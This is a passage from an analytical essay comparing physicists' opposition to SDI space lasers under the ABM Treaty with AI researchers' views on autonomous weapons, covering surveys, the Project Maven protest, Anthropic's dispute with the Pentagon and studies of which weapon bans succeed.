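
No known poll or petition recorded what physicists thought of the two treaties that the 2015 letter cites, but their opinion of missile defence in space is much better documented. In 1985 and 1986 thousands of American scientists signed pledges not to work on President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space, partly with lasers. A poll of a random sample of physicists found that they opposed the plan by nearly two to one. The letter does not mention this case, which supports its argument less well. A treaty already banned such weapons when the protest began, but the United States left it in 2002 and now plans to put interceptors in orbit.

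### Article V of the ABM Treaty

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system destroys missiles or their warheads in flight. If one superpower could stop most of the other's missiles, the other would probably build more to get through. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in 1972 largely to avoid that arms race.

American scientists helped prepare the way for the treaty. The US Army's proposal to station nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs had alarmed the public. Mian and colleagues recount that Congress then listened to scientists who argued that Soviet forces could easily blind and overwhelm the system. They say this led to the treaty, which is a bolder claim than they make for the test ban, and they say little about what the two governments wanted.

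In Article V each country promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The treaty allowed a few interceptors at fixed sites on the ground. It was much stricter on missile defences in space than the Outer Space Treaty, because it covered non-nuclear systems and their development.

When the ABM Treaty was signed in 1972, a laser that could destroy a missile from space was still a distant prospect. Article II defines an ABM system by its purpose, countering strategic missiles in flight, and describes such systems as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Agreed Statement D, a supplementary text in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972), provides that if ABM systems "based on other physical principles" were created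 later, the two countries would discuss specific limits on them. In 1985, American officials used these two passages to argue that the treaty let them test lasers in space.

### What the Strategic Defense Initiative proposed

On 23 March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as "Star Wars". It covered sensors, computers, interceptor rockets and several kinds of beam weapon.

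Beams appealed to planners because they travel at or near the speed of light. A missile is easiest to find in the first few minutes of its flight, when its engines are burning and it still carries all its warheads. After that it can release ten or more warheads and hundreds of decoys, which coast through space together. Hitting missiles early meant reaching them over Soviet territory within minutes, and satellites armed with lasers seemed a way to do it.

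A chemical laser gets its energy from a reaction, such as that between hydrogen and fluorine, which leaves molecules vibrating with extra energy that they give off as infrared light. A large mirror then aims the light at the missile. Even a perfect beam widens with distance, and the width of the spot it makes is roughly

*w* = *λR* / *D*

where *λ* is the wavelength, *R* is the distance to the target and *D* is the diameter of the mirror. For a hydrogen fluoride laser with a wavelength of 2.8 micrometres, a four-metre mirror and a missile 1,000 kilometres away, the spot is about 70 centimetres across. A flawed beam that spreads twice as wide delivers only a quarter of the intensity. Engineers therefore had to improve the quality of the beam as well as its power.

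The plan needed scores or hundreds of these satellites. Bunn's chapter *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, in a book defending the ABM Treaty, gives the programme's own estimate that each would weigh 220,000 pounds, or about 100 tonnes. At the satellite costs of the time, $10,000 to $20,000 a pound, each would have cost $2.2 billion to $4.4 billion.

The X-ray laser was expected to be far lighter because a nuclear bomb would power it. The bomb's radiation would energise several thin rods, and each rod, before the explosion destroyed it, would send a pulse of X-rays at a different missile. Edward Teller, who had opposed the test ban in 1963, claimed that one X-ray laser "the size of an executive desk" might defend against the entire Soviet land-based missile force. The official in charge of nuclear weapons work at Livermore, Teller's laboratory, resigned in protest at such exaggerations.

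An X-ray laser stationed in orbit would have violated Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty because it contained a nuclear weapon. Some of its supporters wanted to keep it on the ground and launch it only when an attack began, which might have avoided violating that article. But any test explosion in space would have violated the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and Article V of the ABM Treaty was also an obstacle to both kinds of laser.

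### The dispute of 1985

On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the ABM Treaty permitted testing and developing defences "involving new physical concepts" and restricted only their deployment. Until then American officials had told Congress and their allies that Article V covered all space-based systems.

Under the new "broad" interpretation, the list of components in Article II was complete. A laser is not an interceptor missile, a launcher or a radar, so Article V would not apply to it. Only Agreed Statement D would then deal with lasers, and since it mentions that somebody might "create" new systems, it would have to allow people to develop and test them.

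Defenders of the traditional interpretation replied that the word "currently" makes the list a set of examples. Statement D calls the future inventions "ABM systems", the term used in Article V. Statement D also begins by referring to the fixed ground sites, where the treaty did allow development and testing, so it doesn't contradict a ban on testing in space. The wording clearly favours the traditional interpretation. The history of the talks also supports it, because in 1971 President Nixon instructed his negotiators to seek a ban on all mobile systems, whatever their technology.

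The best argument for the broad interpretation was that the Soviet side might never have agreed to the traditional one. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, considered the legal question ambiguous. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, his secret memorandum of the day after McFarlane's broadcast, noted that Soviet negotiators had resisted limits on futuristic systems. He still advised against using the broad interpretation for the time being, since the planned five-year, $26 billion programme did not need it. According to Bunn, all the other senior American negotiators rejected the broad interpretation. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* recalled a year later that the chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, had said it would gut the treaty, and that many European allies had objected too.

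Reagan retreated within a week. His directive of 11 October, the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), called the broad interpretation "fully justified" but kept the programme within the traditional one. It acknowledged that this restraint made research slower, more expensive and less certain. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, later complained to Reagan's senior advisers that Delta 181, a test engineers had planned as an interception, was "now redesigned to miss". In late 1987 Congress made the restraint compulsory by barring tests that went beyond the traditional interpretation, and it renewed similar limits in the following years.

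### The pledge

In spring 1985 the programme's science office began recruiting university researchers and quickly received some 3,000 inquiries, which it presented as a sign of academic enthusiasm. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge to refuse the programme's funding. They circulated the pledge among professors and graduate students in the physical sciences, computer science and engineering.

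Thomsen (2018), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, reprints the boycott pledge, whose signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that nobody could build a defence reliable enough to protect the population, that a weaker one would speed up the arms race, and that the programme endangered existing treaties. They also feared that the military would classify university research. Finally, they argued that a well-known university that took the money would add to the programme's prestige and make Congress more willing to fund it. The boycott could therefore have an effect even if the programme found other people to do the work.

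By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and at 12 of them most of the physics professors had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986) reported that by May 1986 the organisers had signatures from 2,800 graduate students and 3,700 faculty members, including 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. Kogut, one of the organisers, later counted nearly 7,000 signatories, 21 of them Nobel laureates, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. A British version drew signatures from 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments it reached, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*.

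Signing carried some risk. Donald Hicks, an under-secretary of defence, had told senators that he disliked giving research money to people who openly rejected his department's aims.

Most of the people who built weapons worked at government and industrial laboratories. They seldom controlled where their funding came from, so for some, a pledge to refuse SDI funding would have meant promising to resign. In June 1986 a group of current and former laboratory scientists published *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress*, asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. They did not promise to refuse any work themselves. The letter's sponsors included J. Carson Mark, who had led theoretical work on bombs at Los Alamos.

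The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the programme, wanted evidence that did not depend on who chose to sign. It hired a polling company to interview 549 physicists, selected at random from the membership of the American Physical Society (APS), the profession's main body in the United States. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* gives the results:

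| Activity | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying SDI systems | 23% | 62% |
| Testing SDI systems | 43% | 49% |
| Basic laboratory research | 77% | 21% |

Of the physicists surveyed, 54 per cent saw SDI as a whole as a step in the wrong direction and 29 per cent disagreed. Those who said they knew most about it were the most opposed. The survey is better evidence of what physicists thought than exists for either treaty cited in the 2015 letter. But more than three-quarters of the sample supported laboratory research, which the boycott's signatories were refusing to do. Jack Ruina was deeply concerned about the programme's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged "extreme caution" about restraining university research or putting pressure on colleagues.

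The programme's chief scientist, James Ionson, said the pledge would have no impact because most signatories worked in irrelevant fields. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the number of applications supports him. In the first months of 1986 his office received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research and could pay for only a tenth of them. Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell graduate student who helped run the campaign, conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it." A refusal delays a weapon only if the people who refuse are hard to replace, and the surplus of proposals suggests that the signatories were not.

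### The American Physical Society's study

In April 1987 the American Physical Society (APS) published a 424-page study of lasers and particle beams as defences against missiles. It was harder to dismiss than a petition because the two physicists who led it, Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of AT&T Bell Laboratories, were laser experts, and the group included staff from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory and from Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory.

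The executive summary, the American Physical Society's *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, estimates that every candidate weapon needed to improve by a factor of at least 100 in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. Some were much further away:

| Type of laser | Best result by 1987 | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride (chemical) | Over 200 kilowatts | At least 100 times |
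| Atomic iodine (chemical) | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times |
| Excimer (ultraviolet, based on the ground) | About 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 10,000 times |

An excimer laser would have needed pulses of at least 100 megajoules, ideally ten a second to attack many missiles. That is an average output of one gigawatt, about as much as a large power station produces. Researchers had demonstrated an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, but nobody had shown that it could become a useful weapon.

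Powerful lasers would not have been enough. The study estimated that the Soviet Union could send half a million warheads and decoys into space, so a defence that destroyed 80 per cent of the missiles during launch would still leave 100,000 objects to sort through. The defence satellites might have needed a hundred or more nuclear reactors just to keep running. The satellites would also have been easy targets, because they would have followed predictable paths and carried delicate mirrors. A laser too weak to stop a missile could still damage them, which gave the attacker an advantage.

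The study concluded that even an informed decision about laser defences would take a decade or more of intensive research, but it did not declare them impossible. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos published a more optimistic paper in May and debated the study's two leaders in *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987). The study left out interceptor rockets, which the SDI office had begun to favour for its first defences while the physicists were still working.

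### The case for the programme

About 90 scientists, half of them physicists, joined a pro-SDI committee under Frederick Seitz of Rockefeller University. They included John Wheeler, a leading theorist, and Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. Their spokesman told a Senate subcommittee that it was unscientific to oppose the programme so early. Supporters at a seminar in November 1985 argued that defence was morally better than relying on the threat of retaliation, and that it could protect against an accidental launch or an attack by a new nuclear power. Simon Worden of the SDI office complained that physicists kept attacking a "perfect defense" that his colleagues were not trying to build. He had a point about the engineers' plans, but Reagan had promised to make nuclear weapons obsolete.

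Supporters have also credited SDI with forcing the Soviet Union to negotiate, arguing that Moscow feared a technological race it could not win. The programme did worry the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 he placed "great emphasis" on getting the United States to promise not to leave the ABM Treaty, according to Reagan's account in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 250*.

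But Reagan would not trade the programme away. Nazarkin's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2024), which gives a Russian view of the talks, names missile defence as the main reason the summits of 1985 and 1986 produced no agreement. Slayton's *Discursive Choices*, a history of the boycott, likewise concludes that SDI stalled arms control. In September 1989 the Soviet Union stopped insisting that the ABM dispute be settled before it would sign a treaty on long-range weapons, and the two countries signed that treaty, START, in 1991. The Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* notes that START contained no limits on missile defence. SDI may have encouraged Soviet offers of deep cuts, but it also delayed the agreement that put such cuts into effect.

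### What stopped the lasers

The space-based chemical laser lost much of its funding in SDI's first few years, after the programme's own studies highlighted how expensive it would be to launch and how easy to destroy. Teller agreed with the critics on this point, saying that "lasers in space won't fill the bill" because they would be terribly expensive and an enemy could destroy them before attacking. Funding rose sharply again after 1987, when managers decided that no other beam weapon would be ready in time to back up their interceptor rockets.

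Congress made the work harder. Automatic budget cuts and the Republicans' loss of the Senate in November 1986 led to bitter arguments over SDI's funding, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to a volume of official documents. But neither Congress nor the end of the Cold War stopped laser research. In the 1990s and early 2000s the Pentagon spent billions of dollars on lasers, including one for aircraft and one for satellites, and CNAS's *Directed Energy Weapons* (2015) records that neither reached maturity.

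The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it was leaving the ABM Treaty, and withdrew in June 2002. Since then, no treaty has prevented it from testing or deploying such a laser in space, yet no country has openly put one there. Physics and cost therefore best explain why the space laser failed. The treaty and Congress probably prevented some tests before 2002, as the changes to Delta 181 suggest. The boycott is the weakest explanation, given how many researchers applied for the money.

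The ban on space-based defences was already 13 years old when the pledge began, so the pledge can at most have helped to protect it. Kogut claimed that the campaign had convinced many members of Congress that SDI was a mistake, but he was one of its organisers. The senators who restricted testing in 1987 argued mainly about the meaning of the treaty and their own constitutional powers, and in Bunn's account their chief allies were the treaty's negotiators. The pledge therefore gives little support to the second premise of the argument from the physicists' example, that developers' support helps to bring a ban about. The campaign before 1972 supports it better, because scientists then gave Congress technical reasons to doubt a particular system that the public already disliked, without needing a boycott.

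### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile shield for the whole United States. His administration soon named it Golden Dome. The plan includes interceptors in orbit. If the United States deploys them, it will be the first country to put weapons there openly, according to *Space security governance* (Raju 2026). Interceptors without nuclear warheads do not violate the Outer Space Treaty. Article V of the ABM Treaty would have banned them, but it is no longer in force.

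The idea resembles Brilliant Pebbles, a late SDI proposal for thousands of small interceptor rockets orbiting separately. Scientists at Livermore estimated that the Soviet Union could shoot these down for a fortieth of what they cost. About 90 per cent of them would be out of range of Soviet missiles at any moment, so an attacker could open a gap by destroying only the other tenth, which gives a tenfold advantage. The remaining factor of four came mostly from rocket size, because a rocket that only has to reach a satellite's altitude can be much smaller than one that puts the satellite into orbit. Launches have become much cheaper since then, but most interceptors in low orbit will still be out of range when an attack begins.

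Trump put the cost of the Golden Dome missile defence project at $175 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that its space-based interceptors alone would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion. A Russian official said in January 2025 that the project ended the prospect of reducing strategic weapons, and Russia and China jointly condemned it in May. Many experts doubt that the interceptors would be reliable or effective. In February 2025, an APS panel published a study of the obstacles to defending the United States against missiles. Raju's 2025 review still describes the space-based interceptors as a plan.

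## Petitions, surveys and refusals to work: what AI developers want

The fourth premise of the argument from the physicists' example is that AI researchers oppose AI weapons. The 2015 letter says that most of them have no interest in building such weapons. The evidence for this opposition is better than the evidence of what physicists thought of the Outer Space Treaty or Protocol IV, which is weak. Most researchers who have answered a direct question about it object to weapons that kill without a human decision. But many of them would accept other military work, and the companies that employ the best-known researchers have mostly become more willing to do it.

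### The letter and the pledge

The 2015 letter now has 34,378 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute. This total combines AI and robotics researchers with "other endorsers", who can be anyone.

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) asked more of its signatories than the letter, which committed nobody to refuse work. They promised not to take part in or support developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. They argued that it is morally wrong to delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine, and that a single group could start an arms race that governments lack the tools to manage.

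More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge when the organisers announced it in Stockholm on 18 July 2018 (Future of Life Institute, 2018). The signatories included the AI company Google DeepMind and its head, Demis Hassabis, as well as Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, Toby Walsh and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. The pledge later reached 5,218 signatures.

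To build a mailing list for the survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) counted 165,226 people who had written AI-related papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024. Even if everyone who signed the pledge or the 2015 letter were on that list, the pledge's signatories would make up about 3 per cent of it and the letter's about a fifth. The comparison is rough, because the field was smaller in 2015 and the list includes scientists who only apply AI in their own subjects.

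The other 97 per cent did not necessarily reject the pledge. Some never saw it. Others may have agreed but disliked petitions, worried about their employers' reaction or objected to a single phrase. The number of signatures is therefore only a lower limit on support. Vignard (2018), in *Manifestos and open letters*, pointed out that not all scientists were convinced of the dangers of autonomous weapons, and that those who were had been the most vocal. She was a UN disarmament researcher who wanted more scientists to take part in the Geneva talks, so she had no reason to play down their concern.

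The organisations' signatures are even harder to interpret. University College London signed the pledge, but its signature doesn't show how many of its computer scientists agreed.

### What researchers told surveys

The most direct survey, in autumn 2019, went to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 replied, about 17 per cent. They overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They objected less to work on military surveillance, and least to work on software for planning military transport and supplies.

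This result fits the letter's claim well if "AI weapons" means lethal autonomous weapons. But five out of six people who received the survey did not answer it, and their views could differ from the respondents'.

A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 20 per cent of researchers reply to a survey and 60 per cent of those oppose a weapon. The true share of opponents among all researchers is

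*S* = *rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*

where *r* is the share who reply, *p* is the share of respondents who oppose the weapon and *q* is the share of non-respondents who oppose it. Here *rp* is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so *S* = 0.12 + 0.8*q*. Nobody knows *q*. If no non-respondent opposes the weapon, *S* is 12 per cent, and if all of them do, it is 92 per cent. Without further assumptions, the survey cannot narrow the answer any more than that.

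Those extremes are unlikely, since it would be strange if everyone who ignored an email held the same opinion. It is more useful to calculate how much non-respondents would have to differ from respondents to overturn the majority. In the example, *S* falls below half once *q* drops below 47.5 per cent, so the majority disappears if non-respondents are about 13 points less opposed than respondents, which could easily happen. If 75 per cent of respondents opposed the weapon and 17 per cent had replied, the non-respondents would have to be about 30 points less opposed. A lopsided result such as the one from 2019 can therefore withstand more non-response bias than a narrow one.

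The surveys probably over-represent researchers who care about the ethics of AI, since they have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. Someone who designs targeting software for an arms company may be forbidden to discuss it, and may publish nothing that would put them on a mailing list. As with the test ban, the profession as a whole may hold different views from the people who design the weapons.

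### Newer and broader surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues ran the newest large survey in June and July 2024 and published it in March 2026. They invited 99,516 authors and analysed responses from 4,260 of them, or about 4.3 per cent. Their stated response rate of 7.6 per cent corresponds to the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire.

The survey did not cover autonomous weapons, but it did cover how governments should change their funding for different areas of AI. Researchers clearly favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. This is only indirect evidence of their views on autonomous weapons. A person might want a smaller military research budget and still think that some AI weapons are acceptable, or might oppose autonomous weapons while wanting more money for defences against them.

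The survey also included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 11 per cent of respondents named malicious use, and one of them mentioned armed forces among the "bad actors". Only 0.2 per cent named international competition or conflict. Evidently, few AI researchers in 2024 worried most about weapons, but the question allowed only one worry, so someone who named unemployment could still firmly oppose killer robots. Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for those systems' effects in the world.

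A ban would have to bind China and Russia too, and there is very little evidence about what developers there want. About 300 of the 3,765 people who told O'Donovan and colleagues where they worked, or 8 per cent, named China. The questionnaire was available only in English, and China's military researchers are unlikely to have answered it. No known survey has asked a good sample of Russian AI researchers about autonomous weapons. The letter's claim about "most AI researchers" is therefore best supported for those who publish in English at international conferences. Even for them, the direct evidence is seven years old and predates the full-scale war in Ukraine and the current generation of AI models.

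### Weapons, surveillance and supplies

People who refuse to build an autonomous weapon may still be happy to work for an army. In 2020, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a survey of 160 American AI professionals. Thirty-eight per cent felt positive about working on projects funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. The biggest attraction was the chance to do advanced research on hard problems, according to Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense — with caveats* (2020). Humanitarian projects were the most popular.

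These figures are consistent with the 2019 result because CSET asked about military work in general. One of its scenarios concerned augmented-reality headsets for soldiers, and a respondent could like the headset project but reject a drone that chooses whom to kill. The sample was also small, with a few dozen people giving each answer.

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computer science students in Canada and the United States, asked about military use of their work and offered answers ranging from acceptance to refusal. Students could say that such use was no concern of theirs. They could refuse to join teams that directly supply the military, refuse teams that might contribute indirectly as well, or avoid any company with military contracts. The researchers also asked students to guess what most other job-seeking graduates thought. These guesses matter for a refusal to work because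 people who oppose a project may still join it if they believe everyone else would.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), AI researchers in Montreal, advise colleagues to take one of the stricter positions and avoid military funding even for basic research. In *The implicated scientist*, presented at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference, they argue that basic research gives scientists a "moral shelter" while still serving military aims. They cite an analysis of the Pentagon's calls for grant proposals between 2007 and 2023. Some of these calls listed long-term relationships with the department, or training students for defence work, among the criteria for success.

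If they are right, opposition to autonomous weapons alone would restrain armies less than it seems. Much of what these weapons need, such as software that recognises vehicles in video, also has civilian uses. A researcher who keeps a promise never to build weapons can still publish a better method that an arms company adopts a year later. Physicists who refused to design warheads had less of this problem, because warhead design had few civilian uses.

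### Project Maven and what came after

What developers do under pressure is better evidence of what they want than their survey answers, because refusing work has consequences for them. The best-known case is the 2018 protest at Google over Project Maven. The Pentagon had started the project to help analysts pick out objects in drone footage, and Google was providing computer vision software. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) recounts that Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, had urged colleagues to be careful how they talked about the contract, calling "weaponized AI" one of the most sensitive topics in the field.

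About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published a set of AI principles, which ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms.

The protesters were under 5 per cent of Google's workforce, so developers do not need a majority to change a company's policy. They succeeded because Google was competing hard for AI specialists and could not easily replace them. The Pentagon, however, could replace Google. Other companies took over the work and Maven continued, much as the missile-defence programme of the 1980s found plenty of applicants despite a boycott by thousands of scientists. Maven was also not an autonomous weapon, since people still examined the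 results and decided what to attack. The protesters were therefore objecting to the kind of work that researchers in the 2019 survey minded less.

Employees have since had less success. Workers at Google and Amazon organised sit-ins and petitions against their companies' cloud computing contracts with the Israeli government. In 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after one round of protests and kept its contract. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia credit workers at Microsoft with helping to get the company to reduce its ties with the Israeli military. But journalists had just revealed that an Israeli army unit was storing surveillance data about Palestinians on Microsoft's servers, so the effect of the protests is hard to separate from that of the publicity.

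Company policies have moved in the same direction. In January 2024 OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses, though it kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons. That November Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models. In February 2025 Google dropped the promise about weapons it had made after Maven. Hassabis, who had signed the 2018 pledge, co-wrote the post announcing the new principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. The new principles did not oblige him to break his pledge, but Google had given up a public commitment that other developers could have held it to.

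One reason for the change is money. The potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between 2022 and 2023, according to figures that Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite. Another is that working with arms companies has become normal. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that several leading AI companies have formed partnerships with defence contractors, and they expect armies to add frontier models to their existing tools.

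### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the Pentagon began a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was willing to support military operations, but it refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026).

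Months of negotiations failed. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain, a designation that shuts a company out of military contracts. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the move unprecedented. President Trump also ordered the whole government to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth told military contractors not to do any business with it. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, and it sued.

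Anthropic refused because, it argued, AI is not yet reliable enough to be safely used in autonomous weapons. The signatories of the 2018 pledge object to delegating the decision to kill, however well the machine performs. Somebody who holds Anthropic's view might accept such weapons once they work well, so it supports limits on today's weapons but not necessarily a permanent ban.

The courts have so far disagreed, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations and the two wider orders. She called the government's actions "unlawful retaliation" for the company's views (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under her ruling, the Pentagon could stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, but it could not punish the company outside the disputed contract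 (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

A month later, on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the retaliation claim. It took Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations seriously. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that companies would otherwise risk punishment whenever they refused a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

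Anthropic's rivals did not join its refusal. Within hours of the break in negotiations, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. These terms look similar to what Anthropic wanted, but OpenAI accepted that the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, so the protection depends largely on American law and Pentagon policy, neither of which forbids autonomous weapons. Employees at both Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, which suggests that some developers wanted more than their employers would demand.

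A company's refusal ought to have more effect than an individual's. Fujimoto and Benz point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. Only a few companies can make a frontier model. If all of them had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept those limits, use weaker models or force the companies to comply. Because they did not, Anthropic lost its contract and the Pentagon bought elsewhere. Even a united refusal would have had a limited effect, since a drone can recognise a tank with a far smaller model than Claude, and many companies can make such a model.

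### Developers who want to build them

Some capable AI researchers build weapons because they think it is right. Brandon Tseng, a former US Navy SEAL, helped found Shield AI, a company that makes autonomous aircraft and the software to fly them. In combat he had found that one of the greatest dangers was entering a building without knowing who was inside, and he wanted robots to go in first. Private investors were wary of military AI at the time, but a small Pentagon contract helped the company get started.

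Helsing, a German company that makes AI-enabled attack drones, says its work defends democracies. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who disapprove of the company, report that its chief scientist used to help run Facebook's AI research laboratory and that its staff have co-written papers for leading AI conferences. This suggests that some first-rate researchers are willing to build weapons.

Palmer Luckey, who founded the American weapons company Anduril, argues for autonomous weapons on moral grounds. He points out that armies already use landmines, which cannot distinguish a school bus from a tank, and he sees no moral benefit in making weapons less intelligent. Others argue that a drone that needs a human's approval to attack may be useless when it reaches its target, because jamming can cut its link to the pilot, as happens constantly in Ukraine.

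These reasons do not all support the same weapons. Tseng's concern justifies a robot that scouts a building, but a soldier outside could still decide whether to shoot. Luckey's comparison is fair to landmines, but it assumes that the weapon will recognise the bus in smoke, at night or from an unfamiliar angle, and Anthropic doubts that it would do so reliably. The argument from jamming is the hardest to answer, because jamming gives an army a military reason to remove the human even if everyone involved would rather keep one.

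Developers can also build such weapons while wanting a treaty against them, as Russell allowed in 2015. Governments often take the same position in arms control, arming themselves because their rivals do while preferring that nobody did. People who work at Helsing or Anduril therefore don't necessarily oppose a ban. But their work makes a ban harder to get, because armies that already own a useful weapon have more to give up than armies did when blinding lasers were banned.

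Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, recommend that AI researchers help lead the technical side of arms control instead of leaving it to diplomats. Vignard made a similar request in 2018, when few national delegations in Geneva included anyone with AI expertise. She said governments could dismiss open letters as advocacy but would find it harder to ignore researchers who explained exactly how the technology fails.

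### Whether researchers can move the public

If AI researchers did agree on a ban, their agreement might persuade voters, who could then press their governments. An experiment could test this by telling a random half of its participants that most AI researchers support a ban on autonomous weapons, then comparing the two halves' opinions. No known experiment has done so. The closest work, *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025), reports three experiments on a representative sample of Americans that varied how much a weapon system did without a human. They measured support for using force, trust in the system and how much people blamed a drone's operator for a mistake that killed civilians.

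Polls suggest that the public already has doubts about AI weapons. In a global online survey in 2015, 67 per cent of respondents wanted an international ban on all lethal autonomous weapons, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes. In an American poll published by ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute, 53 per cent thought that AI companies should be allowed to keep their technology out of uses such as autonomous weapons, while 29 per cent thought the military should have full access.

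These opinions are not very firm, however. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study covering nine countries, cites earlier research showing that opposition to lethal autonomy varies with the person and the circumstances. Gallup found in 2025 that 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39 per cent supported it. Support rose to 53 per cent when the pollsters asked people to suppose that other countries were developing such weapons first. The share who strongly supported development roughly doubled, to 25 per cent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). An appeal from scientists would have to contend with the fear that other countries will develop these weapons first.

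## Comparisons across many weapons: which bans succeed

The fifth premise of the argument from the physicists' example is that AI weapons resemble the banned weapons in the ways that made those bans work. No single treaty can show which ways those were, so several researchers have compared attempts to control many weapons, from crossbows to cluster bombs. They broadly agree that states give up weapons they can do without. None of them lists agreement among a weapon's developers as a cause of success.

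### The studies and their factors

Sean Watts, a law professor and US Army Reserve lawyer, reviewed the history of 13 kinds of weapon, beginning with poison and ending with nuclear arms. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, identified six factors that affect whether states will accept limits on a weapon:

- how effective it is
- how novel it is
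- how widely armies have deployed it
- whether military doctors can treat its wounds by their usual methods
- how far it would upset the social or military order
- how notorious it is with the public

Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, compared nine classes of weapon. In her view, attempts to ban crossbows, aerial bombardment, submarines and nuclear weapons failed, while the bans on cluster munitions, landmines, biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers succeeded at least in part. She found eight traits that seem to make success more likely. Later that year Crootof merged them with Watts's six. Three overlapped, and she divided one of her own in two, which makes twelve. On the merged list, a ban is more likely to succeed if:

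- the weapon is ineffective
- armies can achieve the same aim by other means
- the weapon resembles familiar ones, and people understand its effects
- earlier rules cover it or something similar
- it is unlikely to disrupt society or warfare
- armed forces have not yet adopted it
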